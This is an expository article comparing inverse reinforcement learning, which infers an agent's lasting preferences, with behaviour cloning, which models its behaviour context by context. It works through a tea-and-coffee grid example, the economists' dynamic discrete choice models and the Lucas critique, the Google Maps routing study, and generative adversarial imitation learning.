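# Inferring an agent's lasting preferences or modelling its behaviour context by context

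## Rewards, policies and trajectories: the background

People and machines that watch others act usually want to apply what they have seen to new situations. A self-driving car has recordings of drivers on one motorway ramp and must anticipate drivers on another. An economist has records of car purchases under one tax and must forecast purchases under a different one. In each case, an observer has recordings of an agent's actions, but the next situation will not match them exactly, so the observer has to decide what to extract from them.

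There are two main ways to predict what an agent will do in different situations. An observer can infer what the agent wants, then use that to work out what it would do in each new situation. Or the observer can learn the agent's behaviour directly, with a separate model for each situation. The first approach assumes that the agent's wants stay the same when its surroundings change. The second doesn't need that assumption, but it gives the observer little basis for predicting behaviour in a situation that nobody has recorded.

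Machine learning, economics and cognitive science all study the choice between inferring an agent's lasting preferences and modelling its behaviour context by context, and they use largely the same mathematical vocabulary.

### Tea and coffee in a grid of 25 cells

An agent moves one cell at a time around a five-by-five grid. One cell holds a tea shop and another a coffee shop, and barriers block the way between some neighbouring cells. When the agent reaches a shop, it can buy the drink there, which ends the run. It likes both drinks but prefers tea. Someone occasionally moves the shops and barriers. Each layout is one *context*, meaning a particular environment with its own options and obstacles.

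The cell where the agent stands is the *state*, and a step or a purchase is an *action*. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after each action. Here, a step to the right moves the agent one cell to the right unless a barrier blocks it, in which case it stays where it is. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action to represent what the agent prefers. In this example, buying tea is worth 10, buying coffee 8 and everything else 0. A *discount factor*, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent waits for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, tea four steps away is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6.

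A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. The states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning work, write the agent's problem as a search for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

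$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $V(s)$ is the most the agent can expect starting from state $s$. The expectation $E_\pi$ depends on the dynamics, which determine which states follow which actions. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the present state is then a sufficient summary of everything earlier that bears on the decision.

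The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. The tea shop is in the bottom-right corner, four steps along the bottom row, and the coffee shop is three steps up the left-hand column. Tea is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.6, and coffee 8 × 0.9³, about 5.8, so the agent goes right. If a barrier blocks the bottom row just in front of the tea shop, the detour adds two steps and the value of tea drops to 10 × 0.9⁶, about 5.3. The agent then goes up for coffee instead, although its preferences haven't changed. With these numbers, it will walk two steps further for tea than for coffee, but not three.

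Real agents don't always take their best action. If we assumed they did, a single recorded step would rule out every reward function under which that step was not the best action. Most work therefore assumes *softmax choice*, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it picks better actions more often.

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

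$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as the agent normally would, and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the choice is. The agent almost always takes the best action when $\sigma$ is close to zero, and its choices become close to uniformly random as $\sigma$ grows. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent makes one choice between the two shops at the start, with $\sigma$ equal to 1. It heads for tea about 67% of the time in the first layout and about 37% of the time once the barrier is up.

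Researchers disagree about what the noise is. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute it to influences that the agent sees and the observer does not, such as a long queue at the tea shop. Much of the machine-learning work instead assumes that the agent has a direct preference for varying its actions. Both accounts lead to identical choice probabilities. Another line of work treats the noise as error, which is a very different assumption to make when trying to help the agent.

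### Learning the policy or learning the reward

*Behaviour cloning* means learning a policy by supervised learning on recorded pairs of states and actions. The observer chooses a type of model, measures how much its predicted actions differ from the recorded ones, and adjusts the model until the difference is small. The observer needs neither the dynamics nor a reward function, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that the method takes little computation because supervised learning is so well studied.

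*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward it receives. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formally defines the problem as finding the rewards that best explain an agent's trajectories, given those trajectories and the whole Markov decision process except its reward function. In the classical version, the observer must know the dynamics in full, but some newer methods can use recorded transitions between states instead.

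The observer usually guesses a reward function, works out how an agent with those rewards would behave, compares the result with the recordings, then revises the guess and repeats the process. This takes a lot of computation because every round requires at least partly solving the decision process. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so the observer must also choose among them. To get actions from the chosen reward function, the observer must then plan, or train a policy by reinforcement learning.

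Gammelli and colleagues contrast behaviour cloning and IRL using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular junction, which wouldn't help at a junction the expert never visited. IRL might teach it that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and the robot could then look for such roads anywhere in the city.

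The computer scientist Stuart Russell formally posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). One motive, according to an overview on the discussion forum LessWrong, was that the reward functions of humans and animals are not directly visible, so anyone modelling them has to infer those functions from behaviour. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two start from a complete policy, and the third starts from a finite set of trajectories, which is what an observer normally has. Ng and Russell also argued, in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that a reward function transfers better than a policy. Their first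 experiment used a five-by-five grid, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public re-implementation by Shaz-5.

Rawat and Rust trace the control-theory version of the problem to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on linear systems, and the economic version, dynamic discrete choice, to the 1980s. Economists used the softmax formula to estimate rewards from sequences of decisions more than a decade before machine learning researchers took up the problem.

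### Two numbers or 2,500 entries

The same two numbers (10 for tea, 8 for coffee) represent the agent's preference in every layout of the grid. A policy table that lists the agent's usual action in each cell has 25 entries and applies to only one layout, so an observer needs 2,500 entries to cover 100 layouts.

The comparison makes the two numbers look more useful than they are, because an observer cannot tell from 10 and 8 alone whether the agent will turn left or right. The observer also needs the discount factor, $\sigma$ if the agent is noisy, and, most importantly, a map and a planner, which is a procedure that finds good actions given the rewards and the dynamics. The map contains more information than the preference, since it records whether each of the 40 borders between neighbouring cells is open or blocked, and where the two shops are. An observer that can see the new layout does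 not need to store the map, but one that cannot see it has no use for the two numbers.

Dynamic programming, one standard planner, works backwards from the goal. It calculates the value of the cells next to a shop, then of the cells next to those, and so on outwards, reusing the values it already has. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this yields the best action for every starting point, including those the observer did not ask about. In effect, the planner rebuilds the 25-entry table whenever the observer needs it. A *preference model* combines an inferred reward function, a planner and a model of the environment. A *behaviour model* is a learned policy, or a learned distribution over trajectories, with no explicit statement of what the agent wants.

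How badly an old table fails depends on what has changed. After the barrier goes up in front of the tea shop, only two of the 25 entries have to change, provided that the agent goes right first whenever two routes are equally good. But those entries are for the cell where the agent starts and the cell just before the barrier, so an observer who keeps the old table will expect the agent to walk along the bottom row and push against the barrier forever, when it actually goes for coffee. If the tea shop had instead moved to the top-right corner, every entry in the right-hand column would be wrong.

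"Memorising" is a loose word for keeping behaviour, and it covers more than lookup tables. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the cloned policy as a generalisation from the recorded pairs, and a neural network will produce an action for a cell that appears in no recording, based on its resemblance to cells that do. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) begins with a bell curve over actions for simplicity, but allows an arbitrarily complex generative model in its place. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) also counts recent large robot-manipulation projects such as GR00T N1 and Gemini Robotics as behaviour cloning. Both a lookup table and a large network count as memorising here if the observer has fitted them to one setting and would have to refit them for the next. A network that takes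 the layout as an input and trains on many layouts is harder to classify, because it can at least produce an answer in a layout it was not trained on, though it contains no explicit reward function.

### What the observer wants the knowledge for

Which representation is better depends partly on its use, and there are at least four.

Some observers only need to predict what an agent will do. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into dense traffic, which must predict whether the car alongside will brake. Other work forecasts the routes of taxi drivers, or the movements of a patrol that a robot is trying to slip past. These observers want their models to include the agent's mistakes, since the agent will presumably keep making them.

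To *imitate* is to produce the behaviour oneself. In the best-known early application of IRL, which Arora and Doshi also describe, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. An imitator usually wants to reproduce the expert's skill but not the expert's mistakes. This probably explains a disagreement about what behaviour cloning assumes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* says it assumes that the expert acts optimally, while Rawat and Rust say it does not. A policy can be fitted to recordings of a poor expert, but it can be relied on to do the job well only if the expert is good.

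An observer who wants to *help* needs to know the agent's aims, including those that its behaviour fails to achieve. Suppose a tea shop has opened round the corner and the agent does not know. A forecaster should predict that the agent will walk to the coffee shop, but a helper should mention the tea shop. Route recommendation is a commercial example. Rawat and Rust report that researchers at Google applied IRL to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

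The remaining purpose, and the one economists care about most, is to *judge the effect of a change* before it is made. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives little evidence of what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose 2022 study Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what Danish car owners want from their choices under the existing tax, then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could raise total revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most Danes better off. The last finding requires an estimate of what people want, because even an accurate forecast of how many cars they would buy would not show whether they would welcome the change.

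## The case for inferring a persistent preference

The best-known argument for inferring preferences comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In a line that The Gradient quotes, they called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Evidence for one of these three properties is not necessarily evidence for the others.

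### Succinct, robust and transferable

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example of a Markov decision process. Each shot adds one to the score, and a rational player tries to finish with the lowest score. That preference applies on every course. A record of which club a player used from each spot on one course would be enormous, and it wouldn't help predict the same player's shots on another course.

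"Succinct" means that the reward function takes less space to write down than the policy. The saving is largest when the same agent pursues many different goals. Barnes and colleagues (2023) work out how this saving grows for drivers in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Suppose a town has 10,000 road segments with three possible turns at the end of each. A table of rewards has 30,000 entries, whatever the driver's destination. A policy table needs 30,000 entries for each destination, because the right turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. If any segment can be the destination, that makes 300 million entries. In practice, a neural network that takes the destination as an input would need far fewer numbers, so the comparison shows how the problem grows rather than how much memory a real system would use.

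A reward function is "robust" in the sense that it stays correct when the environment changes slightly. Suppose the bottom row of the tea-and-coffee grid runs beside a canal, and ice now makes one step in ten slip sideways. An agent that dislikes cold water will walk one row further in. Its dislike hasn't changed, but several entries in its policy table are now wrong, and the table doesn't show which ones. Arora and Doshi, who credit the point to Russell, argue that even a change in the environment's noise level will probably make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. A copied policy can also fail when the environment stays the same. One wrong step can take the imitator to a place the expert never went, where further mistakes are likely, and Barnes and colleagues note that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. A planner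 with the right rewards and a good map can work out a new route from wherever it ends up.

"Transferable" means the reward function is useful in other environments and to other agents. A delivery robot that can only move diagonally cannot copy the tea drinker's steps, but it can use the numbers 10 and 8 to decide which drink to fetch. Arora and Doshi add that an observer who meets new states may only need to extend the reward function to cover them, but might have to discard the policy.

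### The Lucas critique and the Danish car tax

Economists make a similar argument. Rawat and Rust cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that models of people's underlying preferences and beliefs predict the effects of a new government policy better than fitted summaries of behaviour do. He was criticising the large forecasting models of the time, which consisted of equations fitted to past behaviour, such as how much households spend out of each extra dollar of income. Each equation describes a decision rule, which machine-learning researchers would call a policy. But households choose their decision rules to suit the taxes and prices they expect. If the government changes the taxes, households choose new rules, and the fitted equations no longer describe their behaviour.

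A household that expects a tax rebate to happen only once will probably save most of it. An economist who has seen only temporary rebates may conclude that tax cuts barely affect spending, and will be wrong about a permanent cut. The household wants a steady standard of living in both cases, so an economist who had estimated that preference could have predicted both responses. This is the *Lucas critique*. It depends on the assumption, which Lucas did not prove, that people's tastes stay the same when the rules change.

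Despite the critique, Rawat and Rust accept that fitted summaries can predict the effect of a new policy if similar policies have varied enough in the past. The case for inferring preferences is therefore strongest when a change has no precedent, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars.

In *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish consumers' preferences from nearly 39 million observations of how car ownership changes over time. For each set of taxes, they recomputed the whole market, including trade in used cars, because a cheaper new car also changes what people will pay for an old one. They found that a lower registration tax could raise total revenue even with no other change. They also found that if it were combined with a higher fuel tax, Danes would own more and newer cars but drive them less.

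However, these are simulations. The model fits the ownership data well, but so would a good enough summary of behaviour under the old tax. Rawat and Rust compare such exercises to crash-testing a policy on a computer before introducing it. A real reform would be a much stronger test of whether the estimated preferences persist.

### Separating wants, beliefs and surroundings

Supporters often call preference models *causal*. They mean that these models have separate parts for the agent's preferences, beliefs and surroundings, so an observer can change one part without changing the others.

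Baker and colleagues draw this as a diagram in which an agent's actions depend on its goal and beliefs. The goal comes from the agent's general preferences, and the beliefs come from its general knowledge and what it can see of its environment. The preferences and knowledge carry over from one situation to the next, while the agent forms new goals and beliefs each time.

Suppose the tea shop has closed. If the agent hasn't heard, the observer should change the environment in the model but not the agent's beliefs, and predict that the agent will walk to the tea shop and find the door locked. If the agent has heard, the observer should change both and predict that it will go straight for coffee. A policy table fitted to earlier runs lists only "go right" for the starting cell. It doesn't record whether the agent goes right because it likes tea, thinks the shop is open or finds the other way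 blocked by a barrier.

An observer can also use the separation in reverse, inferring the agent's beliefs when the rewards are obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The researchers assumed that the players wanted to win the game, and used the direction of their serves to infer how they thought each direction affected their chances.

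An observer usually can't infer everything at once. Most work on rewards fixes the agent's beliefs by assumption. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treat the preferences as unknown and the dynamics as known. Baker and colleagues also gave the agent a full view of its maze in the models they tested, and left the wider scheme with separate beliefs for later work. If the real agent is misinformed, an observer who makes these assumptions will mistake its false beliefs for preferences.

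### Matching features

To infer a reward function, the observer first has to decide what it might depend on. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were interested in tasks such as driving, where people can list what matters but find it hard to specify the exact trade-offs. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known *features*:

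$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)=\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features, such as speed or distance to the car in front, and $\theta$ lists their weights. The observer can measure the features but doesn't know the weights.

Under this assumption, an agent's average reward depends only on the reward weights and the agent's average feature totals, where each total is the sum of a feature over a whole run, with later steps discounted. An imitator whose average totals match the expert's therefore earns the same average reward under the expert's true weights, even without learning those weights.

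Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many different reward weights lead to the same feature totals. Matching those totals is enough for imitation in the same environment, but it doesn't give the observer a preference to use in other environments.

### Maximum causal entropy

The most popular way to choose among the possible weights, due to Brian Ziebart and colleagues, is to pick the policy that matches the expert's feature totals and is otherwise as random as possible. *Entropy* measures how random a choice is: it is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and highest if all its actions are equally likely. The reasoning is that the observer shouldn't build in any regularity that the data don't require. As Gleave and Toyer write it, with $\beta$ for the discount factor and $\mathcal{D}$ for the recorded behaviour,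 the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;E_{\pi}\left[-\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]=E_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The first expression is the entropy of the agent's choices, and the constraint requires the policy's feature totals to equal the recorded ones. A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on each feature and adjust the prices until the constraint holds. The policy then takes the softmax form:

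$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\{Q(s,a)-V(s)\},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)+\beta\,E\left[V(s')\mid s,a\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and the prices are the weights $\theta$. These are the ordinary planning equations, except that $V$ is a softened maximum over actions. Because of this resemblance, researchers interpret the weights as rewards, which Gleave and Toyer call "(somewhat) justified". The derivation doesn't require the agent to have a reward function. But if the agent does have one and chooses by softmax, the same procedure finds the weights that make its recorded actions most probable, which is a better reason to call the weights its preferences.

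At each revision, the observer moves its guess at the weights in the direction of

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\underbrace{E_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t\beta^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]}_{\text{observed}}-\underbrace{E_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\beta^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]}_{\text{expected}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the recordings are under the current weights. If the agent buys more tea than the current weights predict, the weight on tea goes up.

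In the simplified grid, the agent makes one choice at the start. Tea is four steps away and coffee three, so the discounted amounts are 0.66 of a tea or 0.73 of a coffee. In the recordings, the agent chooses tea 67% of the time. The observer first guesses that each drink is worth 5, which implies that the agent should choose tea only 41% of the time. The difference between the observed and expected discounted amounts is (0.67 − 0.41) × 0.66, or about 0.17, for tea, and about −0.19 for coffee. Adding these differences to the guesses gives 5.17 and 4.81. With repeated updates, the guesses settle at about 5.7 and 4.2, which imply the observed 67%. The true values, 10 and 8, also give 67%, but once the barrier goes up they imply that the agent will choose tea 37% of the time, while the estimates imply 50%.

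In this method's name, "causal" means only that each action can depend on what the agent knows when it acts, and not on how its luck turns out later. An earlier version, maximum entropy IRL, treats the agent as choosing whole trajectories, which works if the outcome of each action is certain. Gleave and Toyer show the problem with uncertain outcomes using an agent that can take a long, safe path or a risky shortcut. The earlier formula predicts too much risk-taking here, because it treats the agent as if it could accept a small penalty to make the shortcut succeed.

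The method also works with rewards that aren't weighted sums, such as the output of a neural network. Gleave and Toyer say that the feature-matching argument doesn't hold for these rewards, although the method still seems to work well in practice. Researchers have used versions of it to learn rewards from images of grid worlds and for simulated robots.

### The same equations in economics

Economists arrive at the same formula by assuming that some influences on the agent are hidden from the observer. In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, they add a hidden part $\varepsilon(a)$ to the reward for each action $a$, and the agent always picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. Rawat and Rust show that if the hidden parts are independent draws from a type 1 extreme value (or Gumbel) distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, then from the observer's point of view the agent's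 actions have exactly the softmax probabilities, and the equations for $Q$ and $V$ also match.

The reward that machine-learning researchers give for randomness equals, on average, the hidden part of the economists' reward. When an agent takes an action that has probability $\pi$, the hidden part for that action averages $-\sigma\log\pi$. In the grid with $\sigma=1$, this is about 0.4 when the agent goes for tea and 1.1 when it goes for coffee. Coffee is the less likely choice, so when the agent chooses it, something the observer can't see probably made coffee more attractive.

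The agreement between the two fields is weak evidence that the model is right, because both rely on a convenient assumption about randomness. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists adopted theirs largely because it makes the calculations manageable. It requires the hidden influences on one decision to be independent of those on the next. This fails for a driver who always avoids a certain bridge for a reason the observer doesn't know, and the observer may wrongly conclude that the driver dislikes some visible feature of the bridge.

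Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review research on how people choose routes and daily activities in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They find the same equations in a third place, the recursive logit models of transport research. They warn against reading too much into this, because a reward that reproduces people's present routes may still predict poorly how people would respond to a toll or a road closure.

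### Bayes' rule over rewards and goals

Maximum causal entropy IRL gives the observer one reward function. *Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives a probability for every candidate instead. The observer starts with a prior probability $P(r)$ for each reward function $r$, then multiplies it by the probability that an agent with those rewards would have acted as recorded:

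$$P(r\mid \mathcal{D})\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{t}\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the noisy policy of an agent with reward function $r$. When several reward functions explain the recordings equally well, they keep their relative probabilities from the prior. An observer who must act in a new environment can check whether the remaining candidates agree about what to do, and be more careful if they don't.

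Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis criticised the original version's link between rewards and actions as ad hoc. They added a prior over how noisily the agent acts, so that the observer could infer the noise along with the rewards. In their experiments, they accurately recovered the preferences of agents that acted poorly by their own standards, then computed policies that served those preferences better than the agents' own. This is useful to an observer who wants to help, but it depends on the agents' mistakes having roughly the form assumed in the model.

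The main drawback of full Bayesian IRL is the computation it requires. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments. In larger applications, researchers usually find just the single most probable reward function.

Baker and colleagues apply the same rule to goals, as a theory of how people understand each other. They call it *inverse planning*:

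$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, environment})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, environment})\,P(\text{goal})$$

Suppose the observer initially thinks tea and coffee are equally likely goals, each step reduces the agent's utility by 1, and $\sigma$ is 1. A first step to the right has probability 0.88 if the agent wants tea and 0.12 if it wants coffee, so the probability that it wants tea rises from 50% to 88%. After a second step to the right, it is about 99%. Two steps can be enough because the observer has a model of how the agent plans, and an agent that wanted to reach the coffee shop up the left-hand column would be unlikely to go right.

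But a goal differs from a lasting preference. An agent whose goal is tea will take any detour to get it, while an agent that values tea at 10 and coffee at 8 will switch to coffee if the detour is long enough. An agent's goal may also change from day to day, so to predict what it will want next week, the observer has to infer the general preferences behind its goals, which takes evidence from more than one situation.

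### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues at Google conducted what is, by their account, the largest published study of IRL in a real setting. Their road network has 200 million states, each a road segment. They trained on 110 million trips by people navigating with Google Maps and tested on another 10 million trips from different dates within the same two weeks.

They compared the learned rewards with a hand-designed system that picks the fastest route after adding penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in a few places. Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor,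 with the work spread over many processors.

These results support the claim that a reward function can serve many goals. One set of rewards produces routes between any two points on the map, including pairs that nobody travelled between in the training data. This approach is also practical, because Google can calculate the rewards once, store them and run a fast route-finding algorithm for each request. Barnes and colleagues argue that running a learned policy at every step of every requested route would be too slow.

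The support for succinctness is weaker. The best model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate adjustments for individual connections in the road network. That isn't a short description of what drivers want, though it is far smaller than a policy table for every destination. In the nine metropolitan areas used for detailed comparisons, the hand-designed system matched 42.7% of driving routes and the best model matched 50.3%. A reward built from general features of roads, with only 3,900 weights worldwide, matched 45.5%, so the compact preferences that Ng and Russell had in mind account for a little over a third of the gain. The choice between maximum entropy, Bayesian and the researchers' own hybrid method changed the best models' match rate by less than half a percentage point.

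Many of the individual adjustments may not be preferences at all. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned to add a large bonus to that stretch of road. The bonus compensates for the map's error, not for any special liking drivers have for the road, so it would be wrong if someone corrected the map. Although the bonus improved the predictions, the model failed to separate what drivers want from their surroundings.

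The study also doesn't show that preferences transfer to new places. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each region, and accuracy fell when they used one region's model in another. They attribute this to local differences in taste, which was one reason they didn't train in a small area and apply the result worldwide. An adjustment for a particular road in Nottingham can't help in Manila. They also didn't compare IRL with behaviour cloning, so the gain is over a hand-designed system, not a model that learned drivers' behaviour directly.

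Tran and colleagues describe what different tests can establish. Testing a model on unseen trips on the same roads, as the Google study did, can show that it predicts well there. Showing that it transfers requires a different network or population. Showing that it has recovered people's preferences requires a real intervention or data from agents whose rewards are already known. They found that transport research still had limited evidence from real interventions and from transfer between networks.

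## The case for modelling behaviour in each context

Google tested its learned rewards on data from the same roads and the same fortnight as the training data. Passing such a test doesn't require knowing what drivers want. An observer with enough recordings could count which way drivers turn at each junction on their way to each destination, and predict the most common turn. Tran and colleagues argue that what a model learns should match the question it is used to answer, and that a policy can be enough for prediction. People who favour behaviour models start from the same premise and ask what an observer gains from the extra assumptions in a preference model.

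### What a behaviour model can leave out

To infer the values of tea and coffee, the observer had to assume that the agent plans ahead, discounts each step by 0.9, knows where the barriers are and makes errors according to a softmax rule. Any of these assumptions could be false. The agent might go for tea out of habit, follow whoever is in front of it, or never have noticed the coffee shop. A behaviour model works for all of these agents because it only estimates how often the agent takes each action in each state.

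In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) let the expert be any policy, however bad. Their main assumption is that the family of policies the observer searches includes the expert's. It is easier to believe that a large neural network can represent the expert's policy than that a short list of features can capture its reward.

The rewards inferred from the first grid layout overestimated how often the agent would choose tea once the barrier was up. The true figure was 37%. An observer who counts the agent's choices in 100 runs with the barrier in place will get within five percentage points of that figure about seven times in ten, without a planner, a discount factor or a map. Someone has to record those runs, but a delivery company with years of records of the same drivers on the same streets already has comparable data. If next month resembles last month, the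 company can predict its drivers' choices by counting their past ones.

### Marschak's maxim

Economists have argued about this for decades, and the Lucas critique did not settle it, partly because models of preferences had a poor record. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, recalls that published estimates of how taxes and wages affect work were "sometimes absurd". Many economists also concluded from a 1986 paper by Robert LaLonde that the standard methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. A large part of the profession moved to *program evaluation*, which measures a policy's effect by experiment, or by something close to one, without explicitly modelling why people responded.

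Heckman thinks they gave up too much. He and Joseph Hotz found in 1989 that models that passed a check against data from before the training programme gave results close to the experiment's. But he accepts that full models of preferences are hard to compute, hard to replicate and sensitive to their assumptions. His compromise, which he calls *Marschak's maxim* after a 1953 paper by Jacob Marschak, is to estimate only what the decision requires. For many decisions, this is some combination of the agent's preferences and circumstances that stays the same when the policy changes, and it is often much easier to estimate than its parts.

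For example, suppose the tea drinker never errs, and a planner wants to know whether a longer detour will send it to the coffee shop. The planner could estimate the value of tea, the value of coffee and the discount factor. Finding out how many extra steps the agent will walk for tea, which is at most two wherever the shops are, would also answer the question. Many different sets of values and discount factors would lead to that same limit.

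Heckman gives a more realistic example, based on work by Stephen Cameron and Christopher Taber. Suppose people go to college if the expected gain in earnings is larger than the cost. A $1,000 tuition cut then has the same effect on their decision as a $1,000 rise in the expected gain. An economist who has seen tuition vary can therefore forecast the response to a rise in the gain, even if the gain has never changed. Heckman counts this as a success for the structural approach, and he has a point. The economist needs very few estimates, but needs a theory of the decision to know that the two changes are equivalent.

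So the maxim only partly supports behaviour models. Heckman separates three tasks: judging a policy already in place, applying its measured effect to another environment, and forecasting the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. In his view, program evaluation deals only with the first. An observer who follows the maxim can use a record of behaviour while the context stays the same, but when the context changes, the observer has to find something that stays constant, which may be much less than a full reward function.

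### Cloning and its loss

The usual way to clone behaviour is to choose the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. With $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps each, Foster and colleagues write this as

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

where $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the state and action at step $t$ of run $i$. This is the *log loss*. A recorded action adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave it probability 1, about 0.7 if the policy gave it 50%, and about 4.6 if the policy gave it 1%, so the policy pays heavily for ruling out something the agent really does. If the agent leaves the starting cell towards tea in 67 runs out of 100, the loss is lowest when the policy assigns that step a probability of 67%.

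Cloning changes these probabilities directly, with no planning between revisions, so each revision takes little compute. Language models use the same loss to learn to predict the next word.

For actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle, programmers often minimise the squared error instead. This can go badly wrong when there is more than one good way to do something. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass a pillar on the left and half on the right. The steering angle with the smallest squared error is the average, which takes the car into the pillar. In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) list poor generalisation in environments with several solutions among the main weaknesses of learning from demonstrations.

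### Matching where the agent goes

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) noticed that researchers often inferred a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed), planned with it, and then judged the result by how well it imitated the expert. They asked "why, then, must we learn a cost function" if imitation was the aim.

They worked out what the two stages achieve together. Define a policy's *occupancy measure* as the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

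$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

In the grid, this is a table of how often the agent takes each step from each cell, with later steps counting for less. Policies and tables correspond one to one. Ho and Ermon proved that if the observer can choose any cost function, with no penalty for complicated ones, maximum causal entropy IRL followed by planning gives a policy with exactly the expert's table. This is feature matching again, with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, and the costs are again the weights that make the totals agree. An imitator can therefore try to match the table directly, without working out the costs.

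Exact matching is a bad idea with limited recordings, because the imitator would refuse to do anything that nobody happened to record. Ho and Ermon's method, *generative adversarial imitation learning*, uses a softer target, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states as

$$\min_{\pi}\;D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-\lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, $D_{JS}$ measures the difference between the two tables and is zero when they are identical, $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy (not the number of steps), and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to randomness.

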